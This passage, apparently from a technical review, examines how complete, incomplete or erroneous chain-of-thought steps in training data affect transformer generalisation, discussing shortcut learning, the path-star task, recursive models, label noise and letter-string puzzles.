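| Chain traversal | proved for a simplified model; seen in the steps that trained models write | when training has no easy examples |

The evidence for a circuit is strongest for the iteration head, but it comes only from two-layer models. For chain traversal, the evidence is behavioural. In a version of the equation task with a single chain, another language model judged that 98 of 100 correct solutions by Qwen first traced the equations back from the target and then calculated forwards. Attention heads could produce such solutions in many ways.

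Chain traversal is the only one of the four for which the same researchers directly tested the predicted failure. They did so by training on hard examples alone. Other work gives some support to the prediction from sparse dependence. If a model writes only every second running parity, each written token depends on two new bits, and neither bit is useful without the other. The same is true of running products in a group when the elements are random. That may be why He and colleagues' models failed when writing only every second product.

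## Shortcuts in multi-step tasks and how complete the written steps must be

If written steps help because each one depends on only a few earlier tokens, leaving out some steps should make a task harder to learn. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond In-Distribution Success* by training models on the same problems with all, some or none of the steps. Models trained on more complete steps did better on problems of a new size. Wang and colleagues argue that full steps keep the model from learning a shortcut. In other experiments, however, some models learned a shortcut from training data with no steps missing.

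### Three tasks and a change of size

In the first task, the model reads a list of numbers and gives the length of the longest increasing subsequence. This is the largest set of numbers one can pick, going from left to right, so that each is bigger than the last. For the list 48, 49, 26, 47 the answer is 2, and the written steps contain this information:

| Number | Earlier number it extends | Longest run ending here | Longest run so far |
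|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 49 | 48, which has a run of 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 26 | none | 1 | 2 |
| 47 | 26, which has a run of 1 | 2 | 2 |

The models trained on lists of 4 and 16 numbers and took the OOD test on lists of 10.

The second task is path counting. Each position in a row is open or closed, and the model counts the ways to reach the last position by moving one, two or three places at a time. The count for an open position is the sum of the counts for the three positions before it, and the count for a closed position is 0. With four positions, of which only the second is closed, the counts are 1, 0, 2 and 3. Training used rows of 20 and 40 positions, and the OOD test used rows of 30.

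In equation restoration, the model has to work out how some variables are related. Suppose there are 6 condors when there is 1 cheetah, and 12 condors when there are 3 cheetahs. To find the number of condors when there are 5 cheetahs, the written steps set up the equation condors = K₁ × cheetahs + K₂, find that both constants are 3, and calculate the answer, 18. The test problems differ from the training problems in the number of variables and equations. Wang and colleagues call the two versions 21-43 and 21-41, which seems to mean training with two variables and one equation, then testing with four variables and either three equations or one.

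For the first two tasks they trained 6-layer transformers from scratch. For the equations they fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a small pretrained model. These are the accuracies:

| Task | Answers only, ID | Answers only, OOD | With steps, ID | With steps, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path counting | 0.83 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Increasing subsequence | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.995 | 0.75 |
| Equations, 21-43 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
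| Equations, 21-41 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Answer-only models are scored on the final answer alone, while step-trained models are also scored on intermediate values. The table therefore understates the benefit of the steps if every value has to be right, but may overstate it if the score is an average over values.

In the first two tasks, the test length lies between the two training lengths. The steps for a list of 16 numbers begin with the complete steps for its first 10, so training covers everything that a list of 10 requires except stopping there. These two results therefore provide no evidence about lists longer than those in training.

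### Whether the answer-only models learned a shortcut

Wang and colleagues attribute the answer-only failures to shortcuts, but none of their experiments identifies one. On the equation tasks, the answer-only model may not have learned a shortcut at all. It got fewer than half of even the familiar problems right, so the simpler explanation is that it never learned the task.

The subsequence task is stronger evidence, because accuracy there fell from 0.97 to 0.14. If the test lists are ten different numbers in random order, the answer is 4 about 44% of the time, so a model that always answered "4" would score three times as high. The model must therefore be making a systematic error. It might be answering as if the list had 16 numbers, where answers tend to be higher, or it might fail to detect where a list of unfamiliar length ends. Comparing its wrong answers with those expected under each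 explanation would help distinguish the two.

More data didn't solve the problem. With 10 million examples, answer-only models became nearly perfect on the training lengths but still got only about 30% right on the new length. They may have learned a rule that works only at the training lengths, which more examples of those lengths wouldn't correct, or they may simply have been unable to read lists of a new length.

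### Leaving steps out

Wang and colleagues kept each step in the training data with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70%. OOD accuracy generally rose with the share of steps kept, and models trained with 30% or 50% of the steps did poorly. With only 1,000 to 10,000 examples, models trained on full steps scored between 0.55 and 0.75, while those trained on fewer steps stayed below 0.4. In preliminary experiments, removing a fixed portion of the steps considerably reduced OOD accuracy, so they removed steps at random instead, which leaves every kind of step in some examples.

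A model trained on solutions with random gaps also learns to leave gaps in its own solutions. Even if it has learned the rule for each step, it may lose some accuracy because it skips steps at test time, and some because of how intermediate values are scored. Making the model write every step during the test would separate these effects.

Missing steps also matter for pretrained models. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), removing steps from the worked solutions in MetaMathQA lowered accuracy after fine-tuning by up to 27.83%. The researchers then trained a model to find and fill the gaps that human writers leave when a step seems obvious to them. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 43.9% on six maths benchmarks after fine-tuning on the original NuminaMath solutions, and 49.7% after fine-tuning on the repaired ones. A smaller Qwen model gained 3.4 percentage points when the new steps filled detected gaps, but only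 0.6 when they were added at random places, so the benefit doesn't come just from longer solutions.

### The theory behind complete steps

Each written step in these tasks records which earlier results it uses, the new result, and the running answer. Wang and colleagues argue that a model must learn the true dependencies to predict all three. They also construct a transformer of fixed size that can write such steps for inputs of any length up to a chosen bound, which shows that a solution exists but not that training finds it.

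Their explanation for OOD success is that the steps make new problems resemble old ones. They state this as a bound:

D(steps) ≤ (1 − P) × D(answers only)

D measures how far the test distribution is from the training distribution, and P is the probability that the steps of a test problem have occurred in training as the beginning of a longer solution. P is tiny for the subsequence task, because 50 possible numbers give about 10¹⁷ lists of ten, and even 10 million training lists would cover only about one in 10 billion of them. With P this small, the bound guarantees almost no improvement. The step-trained model evidently succeeds by reusing individual steps, which the bound doesn't measure.

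A second argument concerns missing steps. Suppose that leaving a step out of training lowers the model's chance of getting it right from 1 to 1 − ε. If l steps are affected, and the answer is right only if all of them are, accuracy falls to (1 − ε)^l. Wang and colleagues call this a linear model, although the decline is exponential. With ε = 0.1, accuracy would be 59% for five missing steps and 35% for ten. The formula assumes that omitting a step makes it less reliable, which is what needs explaining. It also assumes that any wrong step makes the answer wrong, but in the example above, the answer would still be 2 if 47 were given a run of 1 instead of 2.

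They advise repeating information close to where the model needs it. The subsequence steps copy 48 and its run next to 49, and the equation steps restate the current equations before solving them. Their theoretical reason is that attention fades with distance. Their proof doesn't establish this, because the bound they derive grows with distance, and they then rely on observation to support the decay.

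The experiment is more convincing than the proof:

| Equation task | Repetition | Training accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21-43 | yes | 0.974 | 0.947 |
| 21-43 | no | 0.436 | 0.126 |
| 21-41 | yes | 0.997 | 0.952 |
| 21-41 | no | 0.638 | 0.558 |

Without repetition, the model did badly even on the training distribution. Repetition seems to make the steps learnable, and much of the out-of-distribution gain probably follows from that.

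### A path with every step and nothing learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, devised a task in which the written steps themselves provide a shortcut. Several separate arms lead from a start node, and the model must write the path to a goal at the end of one of them. For example, the two arms might be S → A → B → G and S → P → Q → R. The prompt lists all the links in random order and names S as the start and G as the goal. The correct output is S, A, B, G, which includes every node on the path.

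Under teacher forcing, the model already has the correct A when it learns to predict B, so it only has to find the link that begins at A and can ignore the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this link-following rule a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Only A is hard to predict, because two links leave S. To choose between them, the model has to work back from G to B and from B to A before it writes anything. Once the model can follow links, the later nodes provide no further training signal. It must then learn the whole chain of backward lookups from the loss on A alone, and a partly correct chain does not lower that loss.

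They trained each model on 200,000 graphs and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. These are the accuracies of GPT-2 Large, a pretrained model, on paths of five nodes:

| Number of arms | Guessing an arm | Path written from the start | Path written from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% |

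In the usual order, the model does no better than picking an arm at random. Mamba fails in the same way, and so do small transformers trained from scratch. Some models took little enough compute to train for 500 passes through the data, and the longer training made no difference. This failure is more serious than those of the answer-only models above because it happens on the training distribution. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports the same chance-level result for graphs of various sizes.

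Bachmann and Nagarajan tested for the cheat by supplying a random first node and checking whether the model followed that arm to its end. It nearly always did on graphs with up to ten arms. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a model that could plan would have no link leading back to the correct arm. They got better evidence by changing the training. When they hid the correct earlier nodes, which made link-following impossible, GPT-2 Large solved four of the six graph types they tried. Hiding the nodes also made the task too hard for most of the smaller models to learn.

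This is consistent with the success of CoT training. To choose A, the model needs the backward path G, B, A as its chain of thought. If it writes from the goal, it can find each node from the previous one with a single lookup, whereas if it writes from the start, it must choose A before it has written the nodes that should inform that choice.

### Whether teacher forcing is to blame

In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) disputes the conclusion that ordinary next-token training can't learn this task. Frydenlund reproduced the failure on graphs with as few as nine nodes, even with new graphs generated throughout training, but found several small changes that made the task learnable, including hiding some of the correct nodes, letting the goal be any node on the arm instead of always the last, and mixing arms of different lengths.

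Letting the goal vary and mixing the lengths both leave the cheat available for the later nodes, so the model doesn't need the cheat removed to learn the search. Both changes give the model practice on easier versions of the search. If the goal is sometimes two links from the start, the model can learn one backward lookup, then build on it. Easy examples played a similar role in the chain-traversal experiments.

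Frydenlund also had the model write extra steps before the path. Writing the arm backwards made the task trivial, as expected. Listing the first and last node of every arm worked in only 4 of 80 runs. The models could find the first and last nodes but couldn't match them. The list gives the right information early enough, but each pair skips all the lookups between the two ends of the arm, so the steps have to be small as well as early.

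All of Frydenlund's methods struggled as the graphs grew, and the largest graphs had only 5 arms or 15 nodes per arm. The training data also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) returned to a fixed set of 200,000 graphs and attributes the lower scores of two earlier methods to this change, since their original tests used fresh graphs for every batch. Different training objectives can also help. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), only a model that also learned the order of upcoming tokens scored perfectly on graphs with five arms of length five. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test large language models, which may have learned to search graphs in pretraining.

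### Complete steps with too much in view

In the path-star task, the useful steps come too late. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn the wrong rule even though every step comes at the right time. The models evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result, so the results are 4, 6 and 7.

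A standard CoT model writes each subproblem and result into one long sequence and can attend to all of it. A recursive model opens a separate context for each subproblem. When it computes square(4), that context contains only the expression, and the model passes only the result, 6, back to the larger problem. Both models train on the same calculations and use the same 6-layer transformer.

Let x denote everything written so far and Π(x) the part that belongs to the current subproblem. A rule f is invariant if f(x) = f(x′) whenever Π(x) = Π(x′), so the surrounding text makes no difference. A recursive model is invariant by construction. If it has learned the correct next token for a subproblem in training, it will predict the same token when that subproblem appears inside a larger or deeper expression. This guarantee doesn't cover subproblems absent from training.

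Yang and colleagues prove that a CoT transformer can imitate the recursive model with a fixed number of extra layers and a constant-factor increase in parameters. By the usual bounds, the CoT model therefore needs at most modestly more data for test problems like those in training. For OOD problems, they analyse an idealised learner that always picks the shortest rule that fits its training data. Suppose a fitting rule f, which reads the whole sequence, is shorter than every fitting rule that reads only the subproblem. Then f can't be invariant. If it were, it would give the same correct answers when shown only the subproblem, so it would be a fitting subproblem rule and would have to be shorter than itself. So f must get at least one training subproblem right in its original surroundings but wrong on its own.

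The theorem doesn't show that such a shorter rule exists in ordinary data, or that training a real transformer finds the shortest rule. We need the experiments to test both claims.

In one of them, the full written calculations in training had at most 595 tokens. On calculations 1.5 to 2 times as long, the recursive model scored 99.6% and the CoT model 14.2%. The CoT model had to handle positions beyond those in training, as the iteration head did, so its low score doesn't establish that it had learned a shortcut. The recursive model restarts its position count with each subproblem, so it rarely has to handle an unfamiliar position. On calculations more than five times the training limit, its accuracy fell to 76.4%, but it was 85.0% on those whose subproblems were no longer than the ones in training.

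Yang and colleagues also planted shortcuts, a kind of test missing from the work on subsequences and path counting. In one version, a subexpression returns a digit z, and the model has to square it twice and add another digit, Y. If z is 3, squaring twice gives 81, which ends in 1. In training, Y is always chosen so that the answer equals z, so in this case Y is 2. The CoT model's context still contains z, so the model can copy it. The recursive model's context for the final addition contains only the 1 and the 2. At test time Y might be 5, which makes the correct answer 6 rather than 3.

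The CoT model answered with z in 92.7% of test cases and was right in 7.0%, while the recursive model was right in 87.3%. Across six planted shortcuts, the CoT model's accuracy ranged from 0.3% to 14.7%, and between 69.7% and 99.3% of its answers matched the shortcut. One shortcut depended only on whether the answer was at an odd or even position. The models didn't narrow their attention to the relevant tokens, as the Minimal Context Hypothesis suggests they would.

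This is direct evidence of shortcut learning, but the training conditions were unusually favourable to it. Every training example fitted both the shortcut and the real rule, so the CoT model could fit the data equally well with either. It would be useful to know how few examples with a different Y would change the outcome.

### What makes a shortcut fail

Written steps block a shortcut only if the results the model needs to predict each token are already in its context and the next result follows from them by a rule simple enough to learn. A path written from the start fails the first condition, while random gaps and the list of arm ends fail the second. Even when both conditions hold, as in the expression task, the model can go wrong if an irrelevant feature predicts the token equally well throughout training.

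Wang and colleagues recommend repeating information near where the model needs it, which makes the right rule easier to learn but leaves all the misleading cues in view. Hiding the rest of the sequence removes them. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) takes a similar approach with an "inductive scratchpad", in which the model learns only how to get from one state to the next. This improved generalisation to longer parity and addition problems, whereas fully specified steps without that restriction could generalise poorly.

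Hiding context works only if the designer knows which context each step needs. Otherwise, the designer can vary the training data until the irrelevant cues no longer predict the answer.

The steps do not have to be efficient either. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) compares small models trained to find shortest paths using either efficient or inefficient worked solutions. Those trained on inefficient solutions were more confident about the next token. An inefficient solution may suit a next-token predictor better, provided that each line follows easily from the lines before it.

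## Training data that contain wrong reasoning steps

Solutions written by people or language models often contain mistakes, and there are too many to check by hand when a dataset has hundreds of thousands. Yao and colleagues corrupted their two-hop data to test how much of this noise a model tolerates.

They used the 2-layer model, which gets nearly every ID and OOD question right after training on clean data. As before, ξ is the share of two-hop training examples with random entities in place of the correct ones. The atomic facts stayed correct. These are the accuracies after 20,000 training steps, in per cent:

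| ξ | Wrong answer: ID | OOD | Wrong bridge: ID | OOD | Both wrong: ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 53.3 | 51.3 | 55.4 | 53.7 |
| 0.1 | not tested | not tested | 29.7 | 29.5 | 29.8 | 27.1 |
| 0.2 | 95.1 | 77.6 | 10.6 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 8.4 |
| 0.4 | 86.6 | 49.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 70.4 | 30.9 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| 0.8 | 42.6 | 14.8 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

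Yao and colleagues conclude that wrong answers hardly affect the model when the noise ratio ξ is below 0.2. However, the only value they tested in that range is 0.05, and at 0.2 the model already gets more than a fifth of the OOD questions wrong. Wrong bridge entities do far more harm. At ξ = 0.05 they roughly halve accuracy, almost regardless of whether the answer that follows is right.

When only the answers are wrong, ID accuracy rises early in training and then falls. OOD accuracy is flat at first and climbs while ID accuracy is falling. Yao and colleagues also examined the circuit in this case and found that the model had learned the first stage fairly well, and that the noise had mostly affected the second, the stage trained on the wrong answers.

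### Why random errors can be outvoted

Suppose that 1,000 training examples contain the step from France to Europe, and that 20% of them end in a random entity instead. With 2,000 entities to draw from, the model sees Europe 800 times and each wrong entity about 0.1 times. The usual training loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match these frequencies, so the model should give Europe about 80% and any particular wrong entity about 0.01%. Its top answer is then always right. Even with 80% noise, Europe would have 200 votes against 0.4 for each rival. With N possible wrong entities, the right answer stays on top as long as

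1 − ξ > ξ/N

which for N = 2,000 holds up to a noise level of about 99.95%.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled pictures for every correctly labelled one. About 11 of every 101 labels were then correct, against 10 for each wrong digit, and their best network still scored over 90%. A smaller lead takes more data to detect. To reach 90%, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

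Errors do more harm when they agree with each other. If the wrong examples about France all said "Asia", the model would answer "Asia" instead of "Europe" once they made up more than half of the examples. Rolnick and colleagues tested this by making some wrong labels more common than others. Accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one.

A model can learn an error from a much smaller share of the data if the error depends on the input. Suppose a set of solutions always gives a country's largest city as its capital, which is wrong for 20% of countries. Every example about Australia then names Sydney, so the noise level is 20% overall but 100% for Australia, and the model learns the wrong capital. A language model that writes training data could easily make this kind of mistake, because it may repeat the same misconception whenever the subject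 comes up.

### What the vote leaves unexplained

In the two-hop data at λ = 7.2, an ID fact serves as the second hop in only about seven examples. With 20% noise, about six of these give the right answer and one or two give a wrong one, so the right answer should still nearly always be the most common.

OOD facts never occur in the two-hop training examples, so the training data should be consistent about them. Yet wrong answers in training lower OOD accuracy more than ID accuracy. The noise must therefore damage something more general than individual facts, possibly the model's ability to treat "has natural feature, Peru" like "Peru, has natural feature", which it can learn only from two-hop examples.

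The model also memorises the errors. When 80% of the answers are wrong, its accuracy on the two-hop training examples is 97.3%. This accuracy is presumably measured against the corrupted answers, since the model gets only 42.6% of new in-distribution questions right. If it had ignored the errors and answered correctly, it would match only about 20% of its training answers.

A model can first follow the correct majority of its training examples and later memorise the wrong ones. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers on four-digit addition and two-hop questions, without written reasoning steps and with 5% of the answers wrong. By training step 4,000, the addition model gave the right answer to nearly all the questions for which it had seen only wrong answers. After about step 5,000, it began to give those wrong answers, but it still solved new problems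 almost perfectly.

The model still computed the correct sums after memorising the errors. On about half the corrupted questions, the logit lens showed the first digit of the correct sum in a middle layer and the memorised digit in the next. In the two-hop model, erasing the bridge entity from the hidden states made the memorised wrong answers less likely. Recalling the errors evidently relied on the normal computation.

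Memorisation may also explain why, in the experiment by Yao and colleagues, ID accuracy falls while OOD accuracy rises. Memorised errors can spread to ID test questions because those questions share facts with the corrupted examples, which OOD questions do not. If this is right, stopping training early would preserve ID accuracy but leave OOD accuracy lower. Researchers could test this explanation by tracking the right and wrong answers to the corrupted questions separately, as Du and colleagues did.

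Yao and colleagues trained a model with 5% of the bridge entities wrong, and one corrupted example paired a certain entity and relation with the wrong bridge. The model later wrote the same wrong bridge for a different two-hop question that began with the same entity and relation. When asked the atomic question, it still ranked the right entity higher. So in two-hop questions, one corrupted example had outweighed the atomic fact and probably several correct chains.

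Errors that spread in this way can't account for all the lost accuracy. Even if a single wrong bridge ruined every question with the same first hop, about 69% (0.95^7.2) of ID questions would be unaffected at λ = 7.2 and 5% noise, but the model got only 53% right. OOD accuracy fell just as far, although no corrupted example has an OOD fact as its first hop. The noise probably damages something that all first hops share, such as the way the bridge entity reaches the last token. An ID fact appears in about seven training examples in either role, so it is unclear why this shared part should be so much more fragile than the second hop.

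A model can learn a rule and still have low accuracy. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained a two-layer network to add numbers modulo 113 with up to 80% of the training answers wrong. Each neuron's weights formed a rough wave across the numbers 0 to 112. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron, accuracy on new sums became almost perfect, even at the 80% error rate. The network had learned addition, but the errors it had memorised hid this. The method works because we already know what modular addition should look like in the weights. A more general method, which separated whole neurons, worked less well.

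### Altered and deleted steps in Qwen3-4B

A pretrained model coped much better in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on chains of operations such as reversing or rotating a row of symbols. Each written step states the operation, the input, the output and the operations that remain. In 5%, 10% or 20% of the steps, they picked two of these four elements at random and either replaced them with random symbols or deleted them. These are the accuracies on seven-step chains, longer than any in training:

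| Training data | No noise | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step chains | 88.9% | 90.5% | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| Three- and five-step chains | 94.0% | 94.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Substitution in single steps only | 84.3% | 85.5% | 86.7% | 87.1% |

The noisy runs show no sign of harm, but their slight gains are probably not a real effect. These runs are from an earlier round of experiments with a shorter limit on output length, and most of the differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

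The amount of noise doesn't explain the contrast with the two-hop model. Because the researchers corrupted two of the four elements, the 20% setting makes the output wrong in about 10% of steps. In the two-hop data, a similar error rate, with 10% of bridge entities wrong, reduced accuracy to below 30%.

The two kinds of data differ in how easily a model can work out the correct version of a damaged step. The first two datasets have only five operations and about 5,000 training steps, so each operation has around 1,000 examples, compared with about seven for each two-hop fact. Each step also repeats the previous output as its input, so the correct value often still appears next to the damaged one. A bridge entity appears only once, and nothing else in the example confirms it. Qwen3-4B had also been pretrained, while the two-hop model started from random weights. Training a small model from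 scratch on the symbol task would show how much pretraining contributes.

Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, distinguish two kinds of error. Static noise alters a solution after it is finished, so the later steps still follow from the correct values. Dynamic noise changes a value during the calculation, and the error carries into every later step. They fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a small pretrained model, on written-out addition. With static noise, it learned to add perfectly even when 70% of the digits in every solution were wrong, and failed only at 90%. If an altered digit always differs from the original, 90% is the level at which the right digit is no longer more common than each of the nine wrong ones.

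Dynamic noise did more damage than static noise, even at lower levels. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a model can get past a local error by attending to several earlier steps, which doesn't help if those steps are wrong too. The noise in the Qwen3-4B experiment is static. A wrong bridge entity followed by the right answer is also static noise, but it was as harmful as getting both wrong. Evidently, a local error is harmless only if the model has other information to work from.

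Experiments on school maths also found little harm. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization* corrupted one step in half of 30,000 MetaMathQA solutions. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 39.1% to 37.7% for Llama 2 7B and from 79.2% to 75.7% for Qwen2.5-3B. Qwen's drop is small but much larger than the variation between runs. When Yao and colleagues raised the noise ratio for mathematical expressions to 1.0 but left the final answers correct, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.8%.

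Pretraining may again explain much of this. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B scored 64.4% in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compared with the 14.6% that Yao and colleagues measured. The gap is probably due to differences in prompting or scoring. If the higher figure is closer to the model's real ability, the model had little left to learn from the corrupted solutions.

### Fine-tuning on wrong answers and damaged solutions

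*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* compares several kinds of damage on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 4,600 long maths solutions by another model, and averaged its accuracy over four benchmarks:

| Solutions used for training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
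| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0% |
| 100% of digits replaced | 2.7% |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| 100% of steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| 100% of reasoning steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5% |

They conclude that the structure of a solution matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. But training on solutions with wrong answers loses 3.2 points, a third of the 9.6 points that correct solutions add. The contrast between structure and content also depends partly on how much of each was altered, since shuffling a third of the steps reduced performance about as much as replacing 70% of the digits.

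The digit results fit the majority argument. The replacements are random digits from 0 to 9, so some of them match the original. When 70% of the digits are replaced, the right digit appears 37% of the time and each wrong one 7%. At 100%, all ten are equally likely, and the model becomes useless. So the digits matter, and the model tolerates errors in them only while the right ones remain the most common.

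*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong answers had even less effect. Qwen3-4B attempted 3,000 maths problems 16 times each, producing 22,222 solutions with correct answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. Across several models, training only on the solutions with wrong answers gave 97.7% of the accuracy and 94.7% of the improvement that training on those with correct answers gave.

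After training on wrong answers, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 34.6% of the training problems, compared with 13.1% before training and 36.4% after training on correct solutions, so it didn't simply copy the wrong answers. Yu and colleagues argue that the models mainly learn to organise what they already know into long, step-by-step reasoning. In support, they report that models also improve on new problems after training only on problems they could already solve.

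A wrong final answer can come from a single mistake in an otherwise sound solution. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that adding solutions with wrong answers to the training data improved performance outside the training domain, and they note that many of these solutions contain valid intermediate reasoning. Such experiments show that filtering by final answer can throw away useful data, but they are weaker evidence about training on steps that are mostly wrong.

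*Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) found that replacing half the training solutions with ones that reached wrong answers lowered accuracy by 12.0 points for short solutions and 12.8 for solutions by a Gemma model. It also greatly increased the task's intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of adjustable parameters a model needs to fit it. The researchers attribute this increase to contradictory signals from the wrong solutions, which take more parameters to accommodate. Surprisingly, half-wrong data did more harm here than entirely wrong data did in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. The set-ups differ, but mixing good and bad solutions may be a problem in itself.

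### Traces that belong to another problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, removed any connection between the steps and the problem. They trained transformers from scratch to find a path through a maze. Before the path, the model wrote a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm, listing the cells that the algorithm examined. In one version of the training data, they swapped the traces between mazes but kept the correct paths. They trained on 500,000 mazes, either without loops or with them, and also tested the models on cave-like mazes from a different generator:

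| Trace in training | No loops: same type | No loops: caves | Loops: same type | Loops: caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.1% | not given | not given |
| Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| From another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces did better in every column than those trained on correct traces, and none of their correct paths came with a valid trace. After further training by reinforcement learning, the swapped-trace model reached 99.5% on mazes without loops, and the correct-trace model reached 89.6%.

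These models solved the mazes without correct steps, so calling them robust to noise would be misleading, since a robust model learns the correct steps despite the errors. The trace might help by giving the model more tokens to compute with, as counting to 300 did for Gemini 3 Pro on two-hop questions. The model might also learn general facts about mazes from the trace, such as which cells are neighbours. Training a model to write meaningless filler of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

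Correct traces may even be a disadvantage. Whereas a model trained on swapped traces has to derive the path from the maze itself, one trained on correct traces can learn to derive it from the trace, and then a single mistake among thousands of tokens can make its path wrong.

This would also explain what happened when Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces in a smaller set of 50,000 mazes. A few swaps lowered accuracy, but more swaps raised it again until it matched or exceeded the accuracy from correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. If only some traces are wrong, the model can't rely on the trace or safely ignore it. Havrilla and Iyer saw a similar pattern with addition problems. Accuracy fell to 60% when they deleted 75% of the lines from every solution, but it was 91% when they deleted all the lines.

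Yao and colleagues tested training data with at most 40% of the bridge entities wrong, which may cover only the falling part of such a curve. If every bridge entity were random, the model could learn to ignore them. But it would then have to do both hops without a useful written step, so it should fail on OOD questions as answer-only models do. Irrelevant traces can replace correct ones only when the model can find the answer without the information in the correct traces. The models of He and colleagues could not do this for long group products.

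## Letter-string tests that step-trained models fail

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained transformers on correct step-by-step solutions to letter puzzles. Accuracy was 100% on familiar kinds of puzzle and close to zero on nearly every new kind. They conclude that CoT reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down outside them. Differences in what each test left out of the training data explain much of the apparent conflict with the two-hop models, which handled new combinations of facts almost perfectly.

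### Two operations on a string of letters

The test environment, DataAlchemy, has two main operations. F1 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so NCCY becomes CCYN. Given "APPL F1 F2", the model first writes NCCY and the remaining operation, F2, then writes the answer, CCYN.

The model is given F1 and F2 only as symbols and has to learn their meaning from examples. It isn't given the order of the alphabet either, so for the model F1 is an arbitrary table of 26 letter pairs. Zhao and colleagues trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch, and also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B.

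### New operations and new combinations

These are the shares of outputs in which both the steps and the answer were right:

| Change | Example (training → test) | From scratch | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | F1 F1 → F1 F1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New combination | F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 → F2 F2 | 0.01% | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One new operation | F1 F1 → F1 F2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only new operations | F1 F1 → F2 F2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

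Failure on a new operation is weak evidence that a model cannot reason. If a model is trained only on F1, its training data never includes the symbol F2, and no solver could guess that F2 means moving the first letter to the end. The new combination is a fairer test, because the training data includes both operations, each in first and second place.

Zhao and colleagues also scored the steps and the answers separately:

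| Training | Test | Steps right | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2 | F2 F1 | 0% | 100% |
| F2 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% | 100% |

On "APPL F2 F2", the model correctly writes PPLA as the first step but then gets the answer wrong. In training, F1 always followed an initial F2. A model that kept to this pattern would answer CCYN instead of PLAP, and would be right only on strings such as ANAN, which both operations turn into NANA. There are 26 of these among the 456,976 four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which fits the score of 0.01%. Zhao and colleagues also trace the few correct answers to ANAN.

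Training probably covered the step that goes wrong. On "CCYN F1 F2", the model also writes PPLA and then has to apply F2, and training would have included this example or many like it. Only the original question differs. A recursive model like those described earlier would see just "PPLA F2" at this point, so the original question could not interfere with this step.

Right answers with wrong steps have a simpler cause. A model trained only on F1 F2 writes the steps for F1 F2 whatever the question. It still answers F2 F1 correctly because the two operations give the same result in either order. When asked to apply F1 F1 to HUSP, such a model wrote UHFC, named F2 as the remaining operation, and answered HFCU instead of HUSP. Every question in its training had ended in "F1 F2", so it could answer them all without learning what the symbols meant.

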